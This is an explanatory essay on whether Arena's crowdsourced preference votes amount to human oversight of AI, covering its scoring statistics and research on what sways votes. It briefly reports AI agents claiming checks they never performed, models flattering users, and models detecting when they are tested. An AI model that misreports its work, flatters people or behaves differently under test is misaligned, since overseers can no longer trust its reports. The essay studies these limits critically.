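# Whether crowdsourced preference leaderboards provide human oversight of AI

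## Preference leaderboards, human oversight and the claim that one provides the other

A preference leaderboard is a public ranking of AI models based on votes from large numbers of people, who each compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like better. The largest is Arena, a website that began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. Its text ranking covers large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and it has other rankings for images, video, web search and software agents. Because the votes come from the public and not from the companies that build the models, some investors, and at times Arena itself, have described the rankings as a foundation for trust in AI. That description comes close to claiming that the rankings provide human oversight, and whether they do depends on what a vote records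 and what oversight requires.

### How a visitor casts a vote

In Arena's Battle Mode, a visitor enters a question or task and gets answers from two models whose names the site withholds. The visitor can send follow-up prompts to the same pair before voting. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, the visitor votes for the answer they prefer, and the site then reveals the models' names. After the vote, the site draws new models for the next prompt, even if the visitor stays in the same chat.

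The visitor may also declare a tie, reject both answers or not vote. In mid-2025 LMArena told its users that there was "no pressure to vote if you're unsure which answer is better." It does not pay for votes and considers this a strength, reasoning that unpaid voters take part out of real interest.

Arena lets voters set their own standard of judgement. Its *How It Works* guidance is to "decide which answer best fits your needs." Arena doesn't ask voters to look anything up, give a reason or say how confident they are. Some voters surely do check, but a vote records only which choice they made, whether they ran the code in both answers or skimmed the first paragraph of each.

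Only votes for anonymous models affect the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Votes in Side by Side mode, where visitors choose the two models themselves, do not count, and Direct mode, a conversation with one chosen model, has no vote. Arena turns the votes that count into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking contestants from the results of paired contests. Companies also enter unreleased models under codenames, as OpenAI did with GPT-5, which first appeared on Arena as "summit".

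Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site on April 24, 2023. *Chatbot Arena*, presented by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues in 2024, reports over 1.5 million votes on more than 100 models. The project became a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million that May, $150 million in January 2026 and $200 million in October 2026, the last at a valuation of $3.1 billion. By June 2026, Arena had more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so most conversations end without a vote.

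### What oversight requires

Human oversight means that people examine what an AI system does, find what is wrong with it, and can correct or stop the system. Legal and philosophical accounts add conditions about who the overseer is and what powers they hold, but these four tasks are enough to test whether leaderboards provide oversight.

Catching errors means noticing that something in an answer is wrong. Verifying correctness is harder, since failing to notice a mistake does not establish that there is none. It requires comparing the answer with ground truth, meaning the correct answer or a record of what happened, from a source that does not depend on the judge's opinion. Detecting deception means noticing that a model has misrepresented what it knows or what it did. A correct answer can still be deceptive. If a model gives the right figure but falsely reports having looked it up, a person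 who checks only the figure will miss the deception. Oversight also requires somebody to act on what they find, by fixing, restricting or withdrawing the system.

A person can approve of an answer, in the sense of liking it, while the first three tasks go undone. Suppose a visitor pastes in forty business expenses and asks for the total. One model returns a tidy table, sorted by category, with the total in bold and a note that it added the figures twice. But it left out two of the expenses, so the total is too low, and it never did a second addition. The other model returns only the correct total. The visitor asked because they didn't want to add up forty figures, so they vote for the table without checking either total.

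They have not caught the error, because two missing rows in a long table are hard to see. They have not verified the total either, since that would have meant doing the sum, and nothing on the screen distinguishes a real second addition from an invented one. Because the two totals disagree, an attentive visitor knows that at least one is wrong, but not which. The invented check is realistic. In October 2026, Arena's summary of its own study of AI agents listed "claiming checks they never performed" among the failures of frontier models.

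A vote can also go the way an overseer would want. On their 2024 poster, Chiang and colleagues illustrated the process with a voter who reads two answers, marks one "wrong interpretation" and the other "Correct, well organized", and votes for the second. The voter caught an error and voted accordingly, although good organisation was half of the stated reason. On the same poster, the founders called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Using that metric is compatible with catching errors as long as correct answers are the ones that satisfy people.

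### Who presents the votes as a check on AI

The boldest statements come from investors. Anjney Midha was a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that co-led LMArena's May 2025 funding round. In *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025) called the company "The Reliability Layer for AI" and argued that no business would stake itself on systems "evaluated by their own creators." Midha hoped that "Arena-tested" would become "the Good Housekeeping seal for AI," after the American magazine's mark of approval for household products. The label would mean that a system had been "validated by millions of real users" and had not merely done well on hand-picked tests.

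The same essay looks forward to models reliable enough for hospitals to trust their diagnoses and courts to trust their analysis. Midha mentions hospitals and courts as places where reliable models would matter, without saying that votes could certify a diagnosis, and the company planned to add "safety-critical assessments" later. Still, "validated" is a strong word for what happens in Battle Mode, and a reader could easily conclude from it that the votes establish that a system works.

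LMArena's announcement of that round used similar language. The company promised to remain a "neutral, open, community-driven space for evaluating and improving AI reliability" and wrote, "If we want trustworthy AI, the evaluations themselves must be trustworthy too." It also quoted another investor, Andy Konwinski of Laude Ventures, who expected such work to shape how the field "advances and holds itself accountable." Konwinski's statement is perhaps the closest to oversight of all those from 2025, since accountability implies that somebody answers for faults.

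Soon afterwards LMArena wrote that "Keeping humans in the loop to AI progress is important." In engineering, a human in the loop is usually a person who must approve a machine's decision or can override it. In LMArena's looser version, people's preferences feed into the development of later models.

LMArena used more ambitious language in January 2026. In *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, it credited its voters with proving that people's everyday use of AI can support the infrastructure needed "to ensure the responsible deployment of AI", and said it was honoured to serve as "the voice of humans shaping and improving AI". The Next Web (2026), covering the same investment, wrote that business buyers no longer ask how to get AI, "but which AI to trust", and that vendors' claims and classical benchmarks do not always predict reliability in use.

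Arena made its strongest statement about its own role when it announced its $200 million round of October 8, 2026, under the title *Measuring the AI Frontier for Real-World Alignment*. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 quoted the announcement in translation in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). In that translation, Arena said that AI is developing faster than people's ability to evaluate it, and that fixed benchmarks stop working once a model detects that it is being tested. It concluded that the world needs a neutral third party to examine whether AI is safe in actual use and behaves as people expect, and said it was beginning to take on that role. A second Chinese report, by 杨 (2026), *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*, paraphrased the passage without mentioning safety, saying that the neutral third party measures how models actually perform for real users.

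The subject of the statement matters more than the difference between the two renderings. Arena was introducing its Alignment Index, a new measurement drawn from 90,000 sessions of AI agents at work. Its talk of a neutral third party was about that index, not the pairwise votes.

### What Arena claims for the votes themselves

The company is usually more careful when it describes the votes. LMArena wrote in 2025 that the leaderboard is "designed to show which AI models people genuinely prefer." The same post called preferences "subjective, diverse, and complex" and said a model "just has to be better, in the eyes of the community." Arena bases its case for open participation on "real-world diversity and lived experience, not just expert opinion." The mission statement on its site, "To measure and advance the frontier of AI for real-world use", doesn't mention safety or oversight. Some investors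 are restrained too. Felicis, which co-led the January 2026 round, called Arena a "human-driven benchmark and data source". The Next Web wrote more bluntly that "LMArena isn't about whether a model produces a factually correct answer."

In July 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard that takes into account how accurate a model's answers are as well as how much people like them. This also suggests that the company's staff don't think preference measures accuracy well enough on its own.

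Arena and its investors use words like "reliability", "trustworthy" and "responsible deployment" about the platform as a whole, and its most visible product is a ranking by preference. Someone who reads a funding announcement and then looks at the leaderboard could reasonably suppose that the models at the top are the ones people have checked, although it would be unfair to accuse Arena of claiming outright that its votes amount to oversight.

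### The claim as an argument

None of these statements spells out the reasoning that leads from votes to oversight. A fair reconstruction has four premises:

1. Votes are human judgements of AI outputs.
2. Those judgements respond to error and deception. Other things being equal, an answer that contains a mistake or a false report wins less often.
3. The ranking preserves that response, so that models which err or deceive more end up lower.
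4. The ranking affects which models companies release and how they develop them.

If all four hold, the public finds faults in AI models through the leaderboard, and companies act on them. This would be oversight of models rather than of single answers. Nobody goes back to correct the expense total, but a model that often omits entries falls in the ranking, which gives its developer a reason to fix it.

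The premise that votes are human judgements is easy to accept, since people cast them. It does not cover the automatic AutoEval scores that Arena introduced in July 2026 to rate models while human votes accumulate. It also does not specify what voters are judging, and they press the same button whether they mean that an answer suits them or that it is right.

The premise that the judgements respond to error is more demanding, but it does not require most voters to notice mistakes. Suppose that of 100 voters only ten notice a mistake and vote against it, while the other ninety have no view and split evenly. The sound answer gets 55 votes and the faulty one 45. A single vote is weak evidence of which answer is sound, but over thousands of votes a gap of that size is easy to see. If the ninety instead favour the faulty answer by 50 to 40, perhaps because it is longer or sounds more confident,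 each answer gets 50 votes and the gap disappears. The premise therefore requires the careful voters to outweigh whatever sways the rest. In its favour, LMArena points out that people judge answers to their own prompts, and that its voters include subject-matter experts "you can't hire through labeling firms".

Arena combines these votes into a ranking and tells visitors that "The more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." The argument requires the ranking to be reliable about errors as well as preferences. But a model's score draws on requests of every kind, from poems to bug fixes, and many of them have no wrong answer. Averaging the votes may also dilute any penalty for mistakes, because people had other reasons for their choices.

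The evidence that leaderboards affect releases starts with Arena's own statements. Arena tells visitors that feedback from the site "directly influences how new AI models are developed, refined, and released", and it passes some of that feedback to developers. In 2025 LMArena wrote that users' preferences had "already changed how models are trained, which ones get released", and what laboratories improve next. The claim that leaderboards provide oversight depends on this effect to cover the fourth task of oversight, acting on what people find, and to distinguish a leaderboard from an opinion poll.

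The argument depends on all of its premises, so strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. A ranking's influence on developers is an advantage only if voters mark down errors and deception. If voters mainly reward something else, the ranking pushes developers towards that instead.

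## What an Arena score estimates

A vote compares two answers to one prompt, but the leaderboard gives each model a single number. If the ranking is to reflect anything voters noticed about errors, that information has to survive the step from votes to scores. Arena takes this step with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every contestant has one score, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often one beats the other. On Arena's scale, the chance that model i beats model j is

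1 / (1 + 10^((Rj − Ri) / 400))

where Ri and Rj are the two Arena scores. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or ten wins for every loss.

### From votes to scores

Arena chooses the scores that would have made the votes people cast most probable. Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 60 of 100. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points, so A scores about 140 points above C. The formula then predicts that A would beat C 69% of the time, although nobody has compared them. If visitors do compare them and A wins only 60% of the votes, no set of scores can match all three results exactly, so the calculated scores are a compromise.

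Arena shows some pairs of models more often than others, favouring those whose results will reduce its uncertainty most. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by finding the scores that maximise the sum, over all votes, of (1/P) × log p, where p is the probability that the scores give to the actual outcome and P is how often Arena shows that pair. Dividing by P stops the most frequent match-ups from dominating. The code that LMArena published in December 2025 fits the same basic model, with a reweighting for models with few votes and an extension for style control, which adjusts for length and formatting.

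An Arena score is fitted to all the votes together. People often call it an Elo rating, after the chess system, but chess ratings are updated after each game. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) points out that a running score never converges on the true one. A fitted score does, provided that a true score exists.

### The top ten in September 2026

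IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of Arena's rankings, lists the top ten models overall for the week of August 31 to September 6. The table shows five of these models, and its last column applies the formula to the gap between each model's score and the leader's.

| Place | Model | Arena score | Votes | Leader's predicted share against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 | – |
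| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 | 50.3% |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 | 50.4% |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 ± 3 | 76,015 | 51.3% |
| 10 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 1492 ± 5 | 24,064 | 52.2% |

The top-ranked model therefore gets about 52 wins in every 100 votes against the tenth, counting a tie as half a win for each side. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) attributes this rule to Arena. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, of which 27.5% were ties or rejections of both answers. If that share still holds and both kinds of vote count as half wins, the leader beats the tenth model outright in about 38 of every 100 votes and loses outright in about 34.

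The figures after the ± sign give 95% confidence intervals. If the model's assumptions hold, intervals calculated this way contain the true score 95 times in 100. Since November 2025, Arena has also published a rank spread, which gives the best and worst places a model could hold given all the models' intervals. A model's best place is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst place is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own.

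By this calculation, the leader could rank anywhere from first to at least sixth, and the newcomer in third place anywhere from first to at least eleventh. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Under that rule, even the first and tenth models are tied, because the tenth, Muse Spark 1.1, could rank as high as fourth. But their confidence intervals, 1502 to 1512 and 1487 to 1497, do not overlap, so visitors almost certainly prefer the first model to the tenth, though by a very small margin.

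### A score with no pass mark

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 500 points to every model's score would change none of its predictions, so a score of 1507 means nothing by itself. An Arena score describes which models these visitors preferred to which others, on the prompts they happened to send. It doesn't show whether an answer was good enough. If every model began to make twice as many mistakes, and voters minded those mistakes equally in every model, the scores could stay the same.

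A voter who finds both answers unacceptable can choose "both are bad", the only absolute judgement available, but this has little effect on a relative score. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) compute their own ratings by counting such a vote as half a win for each model, just as they would if both answers had been excellent. The vote pulls the two scores towards each other but cannot lower both.

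Chen and colleagues tested whether the rate of these rejections changes over time when the models stay the same. They used 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions, and compared each pair of models only with itself. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had many votes in both 2023 and 2024, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

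Harder questions don't seem to explain the rise. After the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, content, difficulty and length, it was still 1.57 points a month. The rise also appeared within the same voters over time, and voters who joined later were harsher on their first vote. Relative judgements barely changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, while rejections of the same pairs rose by 1.91 points a month.

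Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether people raised their standards or read the answers more closely. Closer reading would be good for oversight, because voters would be finding more faults. But the faults that led them to reject both answers would hardly affect the ranking. Across the whole site, a typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023, a large improvement. Yet visitors rejected both answers in 20.6% of votes at the end of the period, up from 19.4% at the start.

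### Who votes and what they ask

Little is known about the voters. The public log for 2023 and 2024 identifies them only by a scrambled code derived from their network address, and does not record their age, occupation or country. Chen and colleagues counted 491,867 such codes. The most active 1% cast 22% of the votes on fixed-version models, and about 57% of those votes concerned prompts in English. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) observes that the data reflect each voter's decisions to use Arena and then to vote.

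The prompts are better documented. Jung and colleagues sorted their 135,634 comparisons into 400 topics and found that about 30% concerned programming and software development. More than a thousand prompts were only a greeting, such as "hi there". The two replies to a greeting seldom differ much, but visitors still picked a winner in 79% of these cases. In another 205 prompts, visitors asked, in slightly different words, how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a well-known trick question for language models.

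According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), about a third of all prompts qualify for its "hard" category and 5.5% for its "expert" category. An overall score therefore depends mostly on requests that are not especially demanding, and expert work, where mistakes may be hardest to see, contributes little to it.

### When near-copies compete

The example of A, B and C relied on a strong assumption, that the votes on two pairs determine how the third will turn out. The assumption follows from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out in 1959, which holds that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. A year later the economist Gerard Debreu objected that near-identical options violate it. Someone choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music compares them on the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more reliably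 than its general appeal would predict.

AI companies regularly release near-copies of their models, as new versions and in several sizes. Bakshi and colleagues tested Debreu's objection on 1.8 million Arena votes covering 129 models. Votes between versions of the same model were as lopsided as a score gap 1.37 times the actual one would predict. The multiplier was 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, the larger version of Meta's Llama 3 won 64.7% of the 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller one, while the two models' results against other models implied 60.3%.

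The practical effect is small. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for family relationships, scores changed by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, mainly because about 89% of votes compare unrelated models. Seven of the top ten in September 2026 came from Anthropic, so family relationships matter more near the top, but the score gaps there are tiny. Multiplying the gap between the table's two Claude Opus 4.6 entries by 1.37 would change the predicted win rate from 51.0% to 51.4%.

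Arena's votes test only what the axiom implies for choices between two answers, since visitors never see a third. Bakshi and colleagues therefore had four language models choose among three answers. When they pooled the prompts, adding a near-copy of one answer took choices mainly from that answer, as Debreu's objection predicts. Within single prompts, the average effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

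### Groups that one ranking hides

A single score per model also assumes, in effect, a single typical voter. Haghtalab and colleagues show how this can hide disagreement, using an invented example of six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them from a down to f and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. In a second population, opinions are much more mixed, and everybody's favourite is a, b or c. The two populations produce identical results for every pair of models, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks a, b and c at the top for both. That is a good shortlist for the second population, but it gives 40% of the first population the three models they like least.

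Real voters are less sharply divided, but they do disagree. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) paid 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to talk with pairs of anonymous models. They recruited participants to cover different ages, ethnic groups and political views. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model from the French company Mistral came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 54. Despite these differences, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall with a probability of 95.6%. The three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits paid participants for studies and so has a commercial interest in the shortcomings of volunteer voters, but they have released their data.

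Rankings also differ by task. Jung and colleagues compared the order of models within each topic with the overall order, using a correlation that equals 1 when the two agree completely. The correlation was above 0.93 for home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models in the data reached the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. The researchers used a language model to explain these wins, and the explanation it produced was correctness and precision. This is weak evidence at best, but if the explanation is right, voters did reward accuracy on such tasks and the overall ranking largely hid it.

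In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) fitted separate rankings to votes grouped by language and task. They call a vote covered if a ranking gave the winner at least a chosen probability of winning. They report that five of their rankings together covered over 96% of about 89,000 decisive votes, while the single global ranking covered 21%.

That comparison is much weaker than it looks. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings agrees with it, and five random orderings with widely spaced scores would cover 31 votes in 32, or about 97%. Moondra and colleagues also tested the rankings on the same votes they had fitted them to, and some groups had as few as 50 votes. They report that most decisive votes cancel out against an opposite vote on the same pair, but this happens whenever two models are close. If the votes on a pair split 52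 to 48, 96 of every 100 cancel, even when voters aren't divided into camps. The top of the ranking is also not quite as flat as they suggest, because they convert a 50-point gap into a 53% win rate when it is 57% on Arena's scale.

Language may well matter, and the rankings by language separated models more sharply than rankings of randomly grouped votes. The studies of age and topic are better evidence that an overall score averages over real disagreement.

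### AutoEval and the missing voters

A new model has no votes, and collecting enough of them takes days. AutoEval, which Arena launched on July 30, 2026, gives a provisional score in under an hour. It uses a reward model, trained on millions of Arena votes, to predict which answer people would choose.

To score a new model, Arena samples real prompts from the site, along with another model's answer to each, and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model rates both answers, and Arena converts the difference into a fractional vote, such as 0.6 to 0.4. It then combines these artificial votes with human votes on the other models and runs its usual ranking calculation. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" until enough people have voted.

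AutoEval predicts votes well. Arena trained its reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released afterwards. The resulting ranking correlated above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. AutoEval picked the model voters preferred more than 90% of the time when two models' scores differed by over 10 points, and every time when the gap was over 15. No two models in September's top ten were more than 15 points apart.

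When an AutoEval score first appears, no human has judged the new model's answers. The score comes from a reward model that learned to predict approval from earlier visitors' opinions of other models, and it has no more access to ground truth than those visitors had. If the new model makes a kind of mistake that no earlier voter marked down, the reward model has had little chance to learn to penalise it. Arena acknowledges part of the difficulty, noting that obvious failures are becoming rarer, differences in quality are getting subtler and people's preferences keep shifting.

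Human votes later replace the forecast, so the gap matters most in a model's first days. But Arena also suggests using AutoEval to shortlist promising models before a full live evaluation. Models that miss the shortlist may then never receive human votes.

### Random and systematic error

Random error comes from chance, such as who visited that week, what they asked and how they voted when they had no real preference. The choice between two replies to "hi there" is mostly noise, but such noise evens out over thousands of votes. Random error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes about four times as many. In September's table, the interval was ±11 for a model with 2,906 votes and ±3 for one with 76,015. To confirm the first model's 2-point lead over the second by direct comparison, Arena would need about 116,000 votes between those two alone.

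Even random error can be larger than a simple calculation suggests. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes in the 2024 data varied more than they would if each were an independent coin flip with the predicted odds. Intervals that assumed independence would have been about 24% too narrow for the 2024 data, but only about 6% too narrow for the 2025 data.

Systematic error pushes results in the same direction, so averaging more votes does not remove it. Suppose that careful checking would favour model A in 52% of comparisons, but visitors enjoy B's friendlier tone and give A only 48%. After 1,000 votes, the margin of error is about 3 points, and it is unclear which model is ahead. After 100,000 votes, the margin is about 0.3 points, and the leaderboard ranks B above A with high statistical confidence.

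In simulations, Bakshi and colleagues found that about 260 direct votes between two closely related models are enough to estimate their win rate to within about 3 percentage points, and that more direct votes keep improving the estimate. An estimate based on votes against other opponents stays 2.5 points off, no matter how many votes are collected. Fitted scores are guaranteed to converge on the truth only if each model has a single true score, and related models do not quite have one.

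What counts as systematic error depends on the question. The large share of programming prompts biases a score as an estimate of what the public prefers, but not as an estimate of what Arena's visitors prefer. An overseer wants to know which models make fewer mistakes, so anything besides accuracy that wins votes is a source of error, including length, charm and deliberate manipulation. The jury theorem, by which a large majority is almost certainly right, does not apply if voters are more often wrong than right. The ±5 beside a score covers only random variation in who voted and how.

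## What sways a vote

Researchers have measured several things besides accuracy that win votes: an answer's length, formatting and tone, the number of sources it cites and how far it agrees with the user. Much of the evidence comes from Arena's own records, where nobody controls what the models write, so it is hard to separate the effect of one feature from the effect of whatever tends to accompany it. Experiments that vary one feature at a time avoid this problem, but they are small, and few ask people to choose between two answers as Arena does.

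### How style control works

In August 2024 GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, shared sixth place on the leaderboard with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users thought was far better. The research group LMSYS, which then ran the site, suspected that presentation partly explained the tie. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the scores.

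The method starts by counting four features of each answer: its length in tokens (words or fragments of words) and its numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, it divides the difference between the two answers by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33, so the same gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between short answers. LMSYS then rescales these figures to make their effects comparable and adds them to the Bradley-Terry model:

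log-odds that A beats B = (score of A − score of B) + g1 × length difference + g2 × list difference + g3 × heading difference + g4 × bold difference

Each coefficient g is the weight of one feature. The calculation chooses the coefficients and scores that together best fit the votes. A model's adjusted score then describes how it would do against opponents whose answers matched its own in length and formatting.

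Length had a coefficient of 0.249, lists 0.031, headings 0.024 and bold text 0.019. If one unit on the rescaled measure is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer that is one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of votes between otherwise equal models. A model whose answers always had that advantage would gain about 43 points on Arena's scale, nearly three times the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026. The same advantage in lists would add about 5 points. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long answers contain more lists.

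The table shows how the adjustment changed the overall rank of six models in 2024.

| Model | Original rank | Adjusted for length only | Adjusted for formatting only | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

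xAI's Grok-2-mini lost twelve places, while Claude 3 Opus gained six. Adjusting for formatting alone helped Claude 3 Opus more than adjusting for length alone, although the formatting coefficients are small. The changes were similar on hard prompts, where GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to tied for first.

Arena still uses style control, which Bakshi and colleagues described in November 2026 as adding length and formatting to each comparison. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also uses style control.

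In a preliminary draft, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, the economist El Hadi Caoui (2025) analysed 85,257 newer Arena votes, from 2024 and 2025, and let tastes vary between voters and between prompts. Caoui estimates that when two models are otherwise equal but one answer is a standard deviation longer (roughly 1,200 tokens), a voter with average tastes picks the longer answer about two thirds of the time. If the answers differ only in that one includes a table, the same voter picks that one about 55% of the time. But tastes differ widely, and about a quarter of voters would prefer the shorter answer. The average length of answers also rose, from 563 tokens in the summer of 2024 to 995 between April and July 2025, and the share containing a table rose from 2% to 10%.

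### Cheerful and confident answers

Counting tokens and headings does not capture tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a Google model to sort Arena's answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, then added tone and the number of emojis to style control. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which the researchers attribute to users who ask a chatbot to insult them. With the new adjustment, xAI's Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

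Those win rates don't adjust for other differences between answers, and cheerful answers may also be longer or better. Once the calculation accounted for the models, length and formatting, tone mattered much less. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emojis made almost no difference, which fits poorly with the common complaint that emojis win votes. However, Caoui, who recorded only whether an answer contained any emojis, did find a small advantage for answers that had them.

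Confidence matters more for oversight, because a confident tone can make a false statement look checked. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They gave five language models of the time hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and with uncertainty. The models summarized news, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Paid crowdworkers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked the errors, and the researchers annotated a sample themselves for comparison.

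Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found them in 24.6%. For the cautious answers, the figures were 7.1% and 12.5%. Crowdworkers therefore reported fewer errors in the assertive answers, even though the researchers found more there. The cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims, which may explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers reported more. The researchers knew their hypothesis when they checked the answers, which could have biased their figures, but only a large bias would produce a gap of that size.

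Longer explanations have a similar effect on trust. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran several experiments with 301 participants in total for *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025. In the experiment on length, 179 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Some answers came with a long explanation, typically about 60 to 115 words, some with a short one of about 24 to 34 words, and others with only a statement of the model's confidence.

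Short explanations made people more confident than no explanation did, and long ones made them more confident still, but people got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the chance that a participant rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement of confidence and no explanation, a difference too small to mean much. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had little besides the prose to judge by. Arena's visitors choose their own questions and may know more about them.

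Participants also trusted confidently worded answers more. This is reasonable if such answers are right more often. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases in which the wording matched the probability the model assigned to its answer, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Confident wording did harm when the model used it regardless of that probability.

Arena's votes show a clearer penalty for hedging than reward for assertiveness. Caoui had a language model label answers as assertive, neutral or tentative. For a voter with average tastes, his estimates imply that an assertive answer wins about 49% of decisive votes against an otherwise equal neutral one, and a tentative answer about 45%. Models may hedge more where their knowledge is weaker, so part of the penalty may reflect worse answers. But if voters also dislike hedging itself, their votes lower models'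 scores for expressing uncertainty, which an overseer would want models to keep doing.

### Citations that support nothing

In March 2025 the site added Search Arena, a section for models that search the web before they answer. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 12,652 votes on 13 models, collected over seven weeks, and adds features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model, as style control does. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209. If the units are read as before, an answer with one standard deviation more citations wins about 55% of votes.

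The researchers then examined whether the citations supported the claims beside them. For about 800 conversations, a language model split each answer into separate claims and compared each claim with the web page cited for it. It labelled the page as supporting the claim, irrelevant to it or contradicting it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so an irrelevant citation was associated with nearly as many extra votes as a supporting one. Some of the irrelevant pages were on a related topic, and some claims went subtly beyond what the page contained, so a voter would have had to open the link to notice the mismatch.

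Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect on votes. Voters who followed the links would presumably have marked those answers down, though a sample of 800 conversations may be too small to show a small penalty.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Answers with many citations may also rest on better research. One version of the search model Sonar Pro won 63.9% of its contests on average, while an otherwise identical version that took in less material from the web won 57.6%. With the number of citations held constant, answers that cited technical sites, blogs or social media did better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did worse. This pattern is not evidence of bias alone, because there were fair reasons to vote against some of the answers that cited Wikipedia. Some cited broad articles that barely addressed the question, and others cited out-of-date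 articles on current events.

Another test in the same study suggests that voters also respond to better information when they can't see citations. The researchers compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search in the ordinary text arena, and hid the citations. The two versions did about equally well over 544 votes, but voters preferred the one with search on requests to look up a fact.

### Agreement with the user

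Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Early research mostly examined how training affects models. According to Hosking and colleagues, Perez and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models were more sycophantic, and Sharma and colleagues found in the same year that training on human preferences can lead models to favour agreement over truthfulness. Later studies have looked more closely at how people rate flattery.

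*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The Decoder describes one case, in which somebody asked whether it had been all right to leave rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

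In the experiments, people rated the quality of sycophantic answers 9% higher on average, according to the 2025 version of the paper, both when they read about a hypothetical situation and when they chatted with a model. They also trusted the sycophantic model's competence and integrity more. Yet a single exchange with it made people less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

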